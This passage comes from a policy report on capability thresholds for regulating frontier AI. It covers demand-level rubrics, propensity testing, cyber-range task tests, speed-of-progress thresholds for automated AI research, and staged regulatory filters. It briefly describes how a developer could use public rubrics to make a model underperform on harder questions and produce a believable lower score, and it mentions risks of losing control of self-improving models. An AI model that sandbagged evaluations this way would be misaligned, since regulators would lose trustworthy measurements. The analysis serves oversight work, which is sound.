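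Someone could write a rubric for hazardous biology, but each level needs example questions, and the examples for the highest levels would show readers what a weapon-maker has to know. The regulator would probably have to keep those levels secret, which would make the ratings harder for outsiders to check.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the method to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. More ability is never a disadvantage on an ordinary question, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, a model might choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. The chance of the best answer is therefore high only within a band:

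P ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (t − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (u − t)))

Here t is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, and k is how sharply success drops outside the band.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested models for risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red or blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Combining these propensities with abilities predicted results better than either alone. This could help estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a cautious model should still face the same capability threshold as any other. The researchers deliberately pushed models' propensities in both directions, and an attacker might do the same.

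### Long tasks with tools

Zhou and colleagues deliberately separate difficulty from length. Ten simple additions get the same rating for quantitative reasoning as one, because the extra sums only add chances to make a mistake. The researchers consider tests that combine many easy questions misleading, since a model can fail them without lacking the ability. In a cyberattack, however, much of the danger lies in completing a long series of steps without a serious mistake. A rater might give every step of a 32-step attack a 3 or lower, and the whole attack would look moderately easy on every scale except length.

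None of the 18 scales covers planning, although the list of abilities the researchers started from includes it. They also left out questions with long answers, which are hard to grade automatically, and limited the models to between 2,000 and 16,384 tokens of output, whereas the 32-step cyber range allows 100 million tokens. They ran o1 on its "low" reasoning setting, so its abilities may have been higher than the study found.

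To cover agents, someone would have to write a planning rubric and collect many long tasks at each level, enough to draw a curve. Each task might take hours to run. Testers would also have to decide which tools to allow, because a model that can search the web needs less knowledge of its own. Burden and colleagues recommend fixing the tools in advance and giving every model the same ones.

### Too few hard questions

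The scale does little to distinguish the strongest models. The rubrics describe levels only up to 5, but even with limited reasoning, o1 averaged 5.33 in the four areas that Burden and colleagues use. Scores above 5 are extrapolations. To get them, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20, and gave this assumption half the weight in fitting the curve. Companies have released much stronger models since, and many would probably have similar scores above 5.

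The researchers had few good questions at level 5+ and suggest a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions that reach the top of the first. This would leave existing ratings unchanged, but it would need raters who can tell a very hard question from an even harder one. Some questions in the study were already beyond the human raters' expertise.

### The rating model and manipulation

A law that named one rating model would depend on that model's owner to keep it available. A replacement might rate questions differently, which would change every model's measured ability even if the models themselves stayed the same. A company would also have a conflict of interest if its model rated the questions that decide whether its other models cross a threshold. Using several rating models from different companies would reduce both problems, especially if human specialists checked a sample of the ratings.

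The rating model may refuse to rate questions about dangerous subjects. GPT-4o failed to give usable ratings for 0.9% of the questions, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filter blocked them. Losing so few questions hardly matters for a general test, but a filter could block a large share of the questions about weapons.

If developers chose the questions, they could pick ones that were unusually hard for their model given the questions' rated level. The regulator should therefore choose the questions and, as with hacking tests, keep some secret. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that public rubrics could help a company that wants its model to underperform. The company could rate the questions itself and have the model fail the harder ones, which would produce a smooth, believable curve at a lower level.

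### Explaining a profile in court

A judge could follow parts of this method quite easily. The rubrics are in ordinary language, and a regulator could explain a decision by pointing to the scales on which a model had reached the required level, which a single overall score would not allow. Burden and colleagues suggest that policymakers publish the threshold and the reasons for it.

But a company could dispute a demand profile on many more grounds than a test of whether a model completed an attack. It could challenge the ratings of the dangerous task, the ratings of thousands of questions, the fitted curve and the rule for combining the scales. A judge might also assume that a model at level 4 can reliably do level-4 tasks, when it fails half of them. A demand profile would be easier to defend as a reason to require further tests than as a reason to halt a model.

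### Letting the results set the difficulty

Other scales infer difficulty from test results instead of rubrics. If strong models solve a question and weak ones don't, a statistical method treats the question as hard. The method usually uses the same S-shaped curve, but it estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions and gives each model a single score.

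This method avoids the errors of a rating model and can use existing results. However, its predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them, so a legal threshold's number would mean little without fixed reference models. New models and tests can also change the estimates for old ones, which the rubric method avoids by estimating each model's ability from that model's results alone.

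A single number can also hide a new danger. If an index were the plain average of 20 tests and a model's score on a hacking test jumped from 10% to 90%, the index would rise by only 4 points.

The EU may use a statistical scale of this kind. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes one to identify "high-impact capabilities", which place a model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The method uses principal components analysis to find the combinations of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. According to a Joint Research Centre summary (2025), experts from several fields would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the method would change every six months to keep up with progress.

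This is closer to a danger threshold than the proposal for general-purpose models, because it determines which models face the heavier duties. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. If regulators kept raising the level to match the newest models, a model that was dangerous last year could fall below it without becoming any safer.

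## Can a threshold be set on the speed of AI progress?

A dangerous new skill may not show up in an overall score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the score can show how quickly models are improving. Several companies use this rate of improvement in their thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

Automated AI research could lead to several kinds of harm, so analysts can't divide it into stages as they could a single attack. If models begin to design their successors, a stronger hacking model might arrive before defenders have dealt with the last one, and the same could happen with models that are more capable in biology. Anterola and colleagues add that the new models might be harder to understand, which would make it easier for developers to lose control of them. An estimate of expected harm would have to cover all these dangers, and no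 past case could supply the numbers, so Anterola and colleagues measure the acceleration of AI progress instead.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which each AI system helps to build a better one. OpenAI wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A speed threshold is meant to detect RSI before it becomes fully autonomous.

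### What the companies have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
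- The pace is also at least double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, over three or more generations of models.
- Automated research has plausibly caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the speed of AI progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, companies normally use 3 times as much compute each year and make training 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

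Anthropic has reworded this criterion repeatedly. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the criterion meant progress in AI capabilities. The July version added the comparison with the fastest earlier pace. It also requires further acceleration to seem likely, where the April version required only that it be possible.

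According to Anthropic's July changelog, the acceleration criterion wouldn't be met if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level or slowed because other sources of improvement were running out. The reason given is that the trend might continue. This makes sense for detecting runaway self-improvement, but it means a company could hand most of its research to AI, and lose much of its ability to supervise that research, without meeting the criterion. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

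OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different wording, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce:

| Company and date | Required speed | How long it must last | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the pace without significant AI help | Two years' progress in one year, observed or expected | Plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times the pace of 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the speed-up |
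| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" above historical rates | Not stated | The model has contributed to the speed-up |

OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the normal pace. A model can also reach this level, called Critical, by being a superhuman research scientist. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The wording may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

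The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both of OpenAI's conditions come too late and that nobody has defined a "generational improvement". It proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. This threshold would be clearer, but METR would need much longer tasks to measure it. By May 2026 its tests contained only a few tasks that the best models couldn't complete.

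### Turning the wording into a test

Anterola and colleagues propose a common rule for all three companies. A model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They connect this to Anthropic's doubling by comparing the extra progress each would produce:

(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Both companies' thresholds amount to an extra year of normal progress, if OpenAI's "several months" means three and both companies start from the same normal pace.

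Even so, a company can meet one rule without meeting the other. A company that kept up three times its normal pace for a year would gain two extra years of progress and exceed Anthropic's doubling, but would never meet the five-times rule. Anterola and colleagues intend their rule as a minimum, and companies could adopt stricter ones.

To apply the rule, evaluators first need a measure with several years of results and room for stronger models to score higher. Anterola and colleagues choose the Epoch Capabilities Index because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models improve. Evaluators then fit a straight line to a company's past scores. The line's slope, r0, is the normal rate of progress.

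The baseline period for this threshold has to stay fixed. If progress speeds up by a third every year, after three years it will be about 2.4 times as fast as at the start. But it will never be twice as fast as the year before, so a doubling would never show up against a baseline that moved forward each year.

Evaluators then compare a company's newest leading model with an earlier one:

r = (new score − old score) / years between releases

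The model crosses the threshold if r / r0 is at least 5 and the releases are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, evaluators compare the new model with an older one.

### Applying it to Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, using a chart in Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model. Mythos Preview scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. The rate was therefore

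(161 − 145) × 365 / 134 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Anthropic's models improved by about 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview's rate was 2.7 times that, below the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

But a 2.7-fold speed-up is more than a doubling, so if that pace lasted, it would by itself meet the simplest reading of Anthropic's criterion. The calculation can't show whether AI caused the speed-up or whether it would continue.

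The figure is also imprecise. The baseline comes from two models instead of a fitted line, and all four scores were read from a chart. If each score were wrong by up to two points, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4, which is below five but could be above or below two.

This outside check tests Anthropic's arithmetic more than its evidence, because the scores are Anthropic's own. Anthropic's version of the index uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, so outsiders can't compare the scores with public ones. METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol also relied partly on the developer's own scores.

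In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

### What a doubling would look like

Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on the index. If the pace changes, the gains would be:

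| Time since the change | Normal pace | Double pace | Five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 points | 7.5 | 18.75 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 12 months | 15 | 30 | 75 |

After six months, a doubling has added only 7.5 points more than normal. That may be hard to see, because every score has some error. If the standard error of each score is 2 points (an invented figure), the 95% margin for the difference between two scores is

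1.96 × √(2² + 2²) ≈ 5.5 points

A true doubling would then usually appear as a gain of 9.5 to 20.5 points, and normal progress as a gain of 2 to 13, so a measured gain of 11 points would fit either. The two ranges stop overlapping only after about nine months. A threshold of five times the normal pace has a practical advantage, because progress that fast would stand out within three months. Evaluators could detect a doubling sooner by using several models instead of two.

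Re-estimating the index can also hide a doubling in the speed of progress. If new benchmarks raised the older model's score by 2 points and lowered the newer one's by 2, a doubled gain of 15 points would shrink to 11, or about 1.5 times normal. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope of the index doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks, but they would check this again after each addition. A regulator could also score both models on the same version of the index, with the same tools and token budgets.

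### What caused the speed-up?

A company can also progress faster by buying more chips or hiring more researchers. In Anthropic's example, a company that increased its compute 27-fold in a year instead of threefold would reach the 81-fold gain with no extra help from AI. This is an extreme case, but compute budgets change quickly. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

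If compute kept growing at its normal rate, AI would have to speed up research by much more than a factor of two. An 81-fold gain is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3. Compute would contribute one factor of 3, so training methods would have to contribute three factors instead of their usual one, which means improving three times as fast as usual.

Companies' figures for how much work AI does don't measure how fast research is progressing. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Research may still have sped up by less than four times, because some of the agents' work may be experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, and people may still have to wait for computers to train the models.

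The share of code written by AI has the same limitation. If coding takes a fraction f of a project and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f / s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. AI could therefore write all of a company's code without doubling the pace of its research.

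Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether models are also improving unusually fast on tests of AI research, and whether the company has suddenly used more compute. A company could get stronger evidence by withholding its newest model from some randomly chosen projects and comparing their progress with the rest. Work on those projects would be slower, and the comparison would be less clear if teams shared their results.

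They also argue that a threshold could ignore why progress sped up, because faster progress raises other risks regardless of the cause. This is reasonable for a threshold that triggers closer scrutiny, though it would cause some false alarms, such as when a company that had fallen behind caught up quickly by distilling a stronger model. Halting automated research would require better evidence about the cause, because a halt would do little about a speed-up that came from new chips.

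### Late results and private data

The main weakness of a speed threshold is that it detects acceleration only after it has begun. At five times the normal pace, a company makes 15 months of normal progress in the three months before the rule can apply. The newest model may then speed up research further, and its score would not show this, because the score reflects only the help developers had while building the model. Anterola and colleagues call the threshold conservative for this reason, meaning that it is a minimum companies should be willing to accept. For preventing a runaway process, however, it errs toward acting too late.

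A company can also lower its measured rate by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 90 days later with the same score, the ratio would have fallen from 2.7 to 1.6, even though its staff could have used the model for research in the meantime. Evaluators should therefore use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders usually don't know that date.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if Anthropic has both concluded that a model crosses the automated research threshold and removed important information from its public risk report. The reviewer would see a nearly complete version of the report and publish comments. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request a review at other times. But if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, and the trust doesn't request a review, nobody outside the company has to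 check that decision.

OpenAI has called for shared measurements of progress towards self-improvement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). It later suggested basing capability limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. If another company's model cut the same text into twice as many tokens and predicted it equally well overall, its perplexity would be only 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.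 Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

A law could instead limit the speed directly. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build a better one. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that he compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A regulator wouldn't need to measure a trend or prove that AI had caused it. If each model helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, ruling out OpenAI's example of one every four weeks.

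The regulator would still have to decide which models count as new and check how companies use them internally. Older models could also keep speeding up research during the wait. Anthropic plans to try its own wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom.

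## Do these measures really do without human standards?

These measures mostly do without human standards, but all five except training compute still refer to people. Speed thresholds, for example, compare AI progress with the pace researchers managed without much help from AI.

A threshold can use a human reference in three ways. The reference can set the pass mark, as when a law covers models that give "expert-level" help. It can help people choose or describe the task, as when testers estimate how long an attack would take a person. It can also help analysts estimate consequences, as when they ask how many people could already carry out the attack without the model.

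One way to identify the role a human figure plays in a threshold is to change the figure and see whether any model moves above or below the threshold. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. If the true figure were 40 hours, the same models would still have completed it, so the estimate only describes the task. But if a court changed its mind about who counts as an expert, some models could move above or below an "expert-level" threshold.

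| Measure | Where people come in | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Nowhere in the threshold itself | None |
| End-to-end task success | The time a person would need, and the kinds of attack people carry out | Task |
| Expected harm | Attackers' skill, and the harm they cause without AI | Consequences |
| Demand level | Schooling, working time and the share of people who would succeed | Task, or pass mark if a regulator chooses a level for its label |
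| Speed of AI progress | The pace of research without much help from AI | Pass mark |

### Compute thresholds compare models with other models

In AGORA's copy, California's SB 53 defines its compute threshold without reference to any level of ability. The only comparison is with other models, in a yearly state review that must consider whether the definition still applies to models "at the frontier". Heim and Koessler also justified compute thresholds by where they fell among the models of 2024, while Hooker complained that no government had justified its number. None of this ties a threshold to what a particular model or a person could do.

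Avoiding human references means giving up a fairly stable point of comparison. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring AI models' abilities relative to other models, because the comparison group changes so quickly. A threshold set relative to the best current models has the same problem. The best model of 2024 may be ordinary by 2027, while what people can do without AI will hardly have changed.

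### Tasks measured in human hours

The Last Ones would be just as good a test without its 20-hour estimate, which only gives readers an idea of the attack's size.

Testers who choose tasks that resemble human attacks could miss some dangers. A model might be dangerous in a way that no person is, for example by searching thousands of programs for flaws at once. Testers can measure this by counting the flaws it finds, without comparing the model with a person. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, an automated system that reported 203 confirmed and previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software.

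Human time matters more in METR's time horizon because it is the unit of measurement. Romero and colleagues think that measuring tasks by the hours a software engineer needs makes comparisons between AI and people more meaningful. But they warn that the engineers are a very specific sample, and that it is biased, as any human sample is.

Suppose the people METR timed took c times as long as typical engineers would. Every model's horizon would be too long by the same factor:

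measured horizon = c × true horizon

If c were 2, a model with a true horizon of 15 hours would appear to have one of 30 hours, and would wrongly cross a threshold of 24. But the measured growth from one model to the next would still be correct, because c cancels:

(c × H2) / (c × H1) = H2 / H1

A threshold on the speed of progress could therefore use human hours safely, as long as the error in those hours is about the same for short and long tasks. The proposal to halt AI self-improvement at a horizon of two months is more vulnerable to this error, because the threshold itself is measured in human time.

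Human time is also a poor guide to danger. The volume scale, one of the demand scales by Zhou and colleagues, rates tasks by how long a fully competent person would need. Its top level covers anything over 1,000 minutes. That would include The Last Ones, at about 1,200 minutes, but it also includes one of the rubric's own examples, checking more than 2,000 simple geography exercises by high-school students.

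### Schooling and expertise in the demand scales

The demand scales refer to people throughout. The knowledge scales follow the stages of education, and a rule of thumb links every level to the share of people who could answer correctly:

| Level | Knowledge required | Time required (volume) | People who would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | 1 second to 1 minute | Nearly everyone |
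| 2 | Middle school | 1 to 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 10 to 100 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 100 to 1,000 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Graduate or beyond | Over 1,000 minutes | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

Zhou and colleagues based the rule on education statistics and the way knowledge becomes more specialised at higher levels, then extended it to all 18 scales:

share of people who succeed at level l ≈ 1 / 10^(l − 1)

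The wording sometimes mentions expertise, as when the top level of quantitative reasoning requires reasoning "at the expert level". The choice of abilities also reflects human ideas about the mind. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all such lists are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

The rule of thumb fits some scales badly. Level 2 on the everyday knowledge scale covers what most adults in a society know, but the rule implies that only one person in ten would succeed. Romero and colleagues also describe level 5 differently, as about one person in 100,000 if each level is ten times rarer than the last. They try to replace the rule with data from human tests, such as the PISA school assessments. Because few of these tests cover a representative sample of humanity, the researchers ask a language model to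 estimate how the world's population would have done.

These problems hardly matter for measuring one ability, because testers work out that ability from the model's own results. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes this point about a later set of rubrics, explaining that the designers had rough population shares in mind when they wrote the levels, but that the calculations depend only on the levels' order and spacing.

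The human reference matters more when testers compare different abilities. Unlike the workplace rubrics, the original method assumes that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another, because testers measure scientific knowledge using only questions that aren't rated higher on any other scale. If the levels for logic were too high compared with those for science, testers would discard science questions they should have kept. Burden and colleagues also need comparable levels for the averages they use to classify models. The rule of thumb is meant to make levels comparable, so an error in it could change which models cross a threshold.

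A regulator could also turn a demand level into a human skill tier by choosing it for how its description sounds. If specialists rate a dangerous task at level 4 for natural sciences, setting the threshold at level 4 makes sense whether or not undergraduates know the material. But if a regulator chooses level 5 because "graduate-level" sounds dangerous, the threshold has the same weakness as "expert-level", since nobody has shown that the harm requires that much knowledge.

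### "Expert-level" in SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but for weapons of mass destruction it also uses the phrase "expert-level assistance". The law's list of definitions, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't explain "expert-level".

A model might know less than a virologist but patiently help a beginner notice and correct mistakes, as a good technician would. If its help could lead to 60 deaths, the risk would meet the numerical condition, but the developer could argue that the help was not expert-level. This ambiguity can also affect the thresholds that large developers set under the law.

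Deleting "expert-level" would fix this without making the law cover much trivial help. The model would still have to contribute materially to the harm, and the law already excludes information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere.

That exclusion is also a human reference, but a useful one. It applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model", so the baseline for the model's output is what people could find without AI. A developer can't excuse its model because a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions.

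SB 53 also covers a model that acts without meaningful human supervision, when its conduct would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. This test compares the model's conduct to human crimes, but doesn't require a court to rank its skill. It may cause a different problem, because crimes such as murder and theft usually depend on intent, which would be hard to establish for a model.

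### Human pass marks that someone has measured

A human pass mark is easier to apply if it is a recorded result instead of a label such as "expert-level". Romero and colleagues report that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and that leading models score 85 to 88%. A threshold of 70% would be clear, and it wouldn't move when specialists began using AI. Calling it "expert-level" would make it sound more meaningful but wouldn't make it a better measure of danger, because good answers to science questions don't show that a model can help someone complete an attack.

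Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress also relies on a human standard, because its baseline is the pace of research without significant help from AI. Nobody has to decide who is an expert, since the baseline comes from the results of past models. However, once AI does much of the research, nobody can measure the unaided pace again, so any error in the baseline will be hard to correct.

OpenAI's alternative condition, a "superhuman research scientist", is much closer to an ordinary skill tier. Evaluators would have to decide which scientists to compare the model with, and on what work.

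### Why harm depends on what people can already do

Measuring expected harm requires human references because the same help adds different amounts of danger depending on who receives it. Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals who attack in large numbers to groups with the abilities of a state. They adapted the tiers from a RAND classification of groups that might steal an AI company's model weights.

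In this invented example, each attacker makes one attempt a year:

| Attackers | Number | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Elite teams | 10 | 50% | 55% | 0.5 |

The model raises the elite teams' chance of success much more than the beginners', but beginners account for nearly all the extra attacks because there are so many of them. A threshold based only on whether the model matched an expert would not reflect this. Analysts have to know who gains a new ability, how many people do and what they could do before.

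Sorting people by skill still creates uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 of the beginners are moderately skilled, and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 2%. They would add 10 successes, the other beginners would add 9, and the total would rise from 10.5 to 19.5. In a risk estimate, analysts can show both totals and explain the difference. But if a law set its limit at 15, whether the model crossed it would depend on how those 1,000 people were classified, and people would again argue about how to define skill levels.

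The baseline also has to be explicit. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares harm with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline. Evaluators don't need a baseline to establish whether a model can do what OpenAI's thresholds describe, but they would need one to estimate how much harm the model adds.

### Explaining a threshold to lawmakers

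Human comparisons are also much easier to understand than most technical measures. Romero and colleagues consider them critical for informing policymakers and the public about risk, because people already have a sense of what other people can and can't do. Most legislators would understand that a model had completed an attack that would take a person 20 hours, but few could interpret an ability level of 4.3.

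Lawmakers can compare AI models with human experts to explain the danger a law addresses, and still use a specified test to decide which models it covers. SB 53 already has a preamble that describes lawmakers' concerns about AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and any comparison with experts could go there.

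## Do the measures agree on the same models, and how can they be combined?

Lawmakers who compare models with experts only in the preamble still have to choose a test. The choice would matter less if every measure identified the same models, but this is hard to check because few models have published results on more than two measures.

This table applies four of the measures to four models. It leaves out the speed of AI progress because that measure describes a series of models rather than a single one.

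| Model | Training compute | The Last Ones (32-step attack) | Added harm a year with public access | Demand level, average of four areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Known: 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Not published | Not published | Known: 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | Not published | Known: 1.7 steps on average, with a tenth of the usual tokens | Not published | Known: 3.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not published | Known: 2 or 3 completions in 10 runs | Estimated: $55.9 or $58.9 billion | Not published |
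| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not published | Known: 6 completions in 10 runs | Estimated: $67.9 billion | Not published |

None of the four models has both a published compute total and a published result on the range, so we can't use them to tell whether a compute threshold would have covered the models that can complete the attack. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP doesn't help, because he didn't say which ones.

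Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's. Its demand level falls between the two cut-offs that Burden and colleagues considered. Both results provide little evidence about danger, because compute is a crude proxy and the cut-offs were meant to identify general-purpose models.

GPT-4o has a slightly higher demand level than Llama, but it completed fewer than two of the attack's 32 steps on average. The small token budget may explain part of this. The demand scales also don't cover planning, so a model can score well on them and still fail early in a long attack.

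The range results and the harm estimates do agree, in that Mythos Preview comes out ahead of GPT-5.5 on both. But the harm estimates depend on the range results. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, a model that completes the range in a fraction s of its runs adds

$49.9 billion + s × $30 billion

of harm a year. The $30 billion is the cost if every extra attack on a large organisation succeeds. The other $49.9 billion is the same for every model, so the two columns are not independent evidence.

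Setting s to zero for Llama would give $49.9 billion, but this would be a guess because Llama has no published range result and the fraud assumptions describe a much newer model.

### Using the measures in stages

A regulator could use the measures one after another, so that the more difficult assessments apply to fewer models. Developers whose models exceed a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to test them. The regulator would then use the results of task tests to determine which safeguards are required. One genuine completion of a task would trigger safeguards, while a model that failed 59 times in a row would be cleared. For models that trigger safeguards, the regulator would use a risk model to help choose between release conditions, such as public access or access limited to vetted customers.

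Two invented models show how this could go wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Does the developer have to test it? | No | Yes |
| Completions of the range, if someone tests it | 3 of 10 | 0 of 59 |
| Outcome | Public release without tests | Cleared for this danger |

Model A's developer used efficient training methods and lets the model work on a problem for a long time. The model can complete the attack, but its compute total is below the threshold, so nobody has to test it. If someone did, the first success would trigger safeguards. The risk model would then estimate added harm of $58.9 billion a year with public access and at most $0.32 billion with vetted customers, which is a good reason to restrict access to them. To justify a halt, the regulator would also need results against a defended network and evidence that the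 developer's safeguards had failed.

Model B took a lot of compute because its developer trained it to translate between hundreds of languages. This false alarm is cheap, since 59 runs cost about $5,000.

The result shows only that model B can't complete this kind of attack. The model might still be able to write convincing fraudulent emails or help with biological weapons, which the range doesn't test.

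The order of the stages also matters. If the regulator skipped the task test and put model B, which is harmless, into the risk calculation, it would look far too dangerous to release, because most of the risk estimate doesn't depend on the range.

### A second way in

Better tests wouldn't catch model A, because it is never tested. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 models would complete the attack one time in five. The compute threshold flags 100 models, including 15 of the 20. With 59 runs each, testers would almost certainly identify all 15, since a model with a 20% success rate has only about one chance in 500,000 of failing every run. They would miss the other five, which are below the threshold and so aren't tested.

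A second entry route would catch some of them. If compute flags a fraction a of the dangerous models and another method independently finds a fraction b, together they find

1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a is 75% and b is 60%, the two methods together catch 90%, or 18 of the 20 models. The gain is smaller if both methods miss the same models. For example, a small model specialised in biology might be below the compute threshold and also do badly on general tests.

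The European Commission can already designate a model regardless of its compute. But someone has to notice the model first, and by then the developer may have published the weights, which nobody can withdraw. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests a quicker route for American law, in which a model would also qualify if it scored high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. Developers often publish benchmark scores at release, so the department could find model A without testing every small model itself. It would have to replace the benchmarks often, because otherwise nearly every new model would eventually score high enough to qualify.

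Some existing models need further review despite falling below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American ones. A capability test would also miss these weaknesses because they are in the models' safeguards, but an assessment of release conditions could take them into account.

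The number of models above the threshold will also grow. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Giving 200 models 59 runs each would cost about $1 million, which is little for the whole industry. Skilled testers and realistic ranges are scarcer than money, and a filter mainly saves testers' time and time on the ranges.

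### Three plans for checking developers

Three documents from 2026 combine a filter with some form of checking, but none makes a specific task test, such as completing a cyber range, the legal trigger for safeguards.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a team led by Scott Singer, advises California on carrying out SB 53. Under the trust-but-verify approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The companies hold much of the expertise, and their disclosures give lawmakers evidence for later rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, also calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the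 technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released more demanding recommendations on 18 November, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies. A panel of four experts advised on the recommendations. According to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the state would also license the auditors and could revoke their licences. These are only recommendations, but Newsom had already signed laws creating a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

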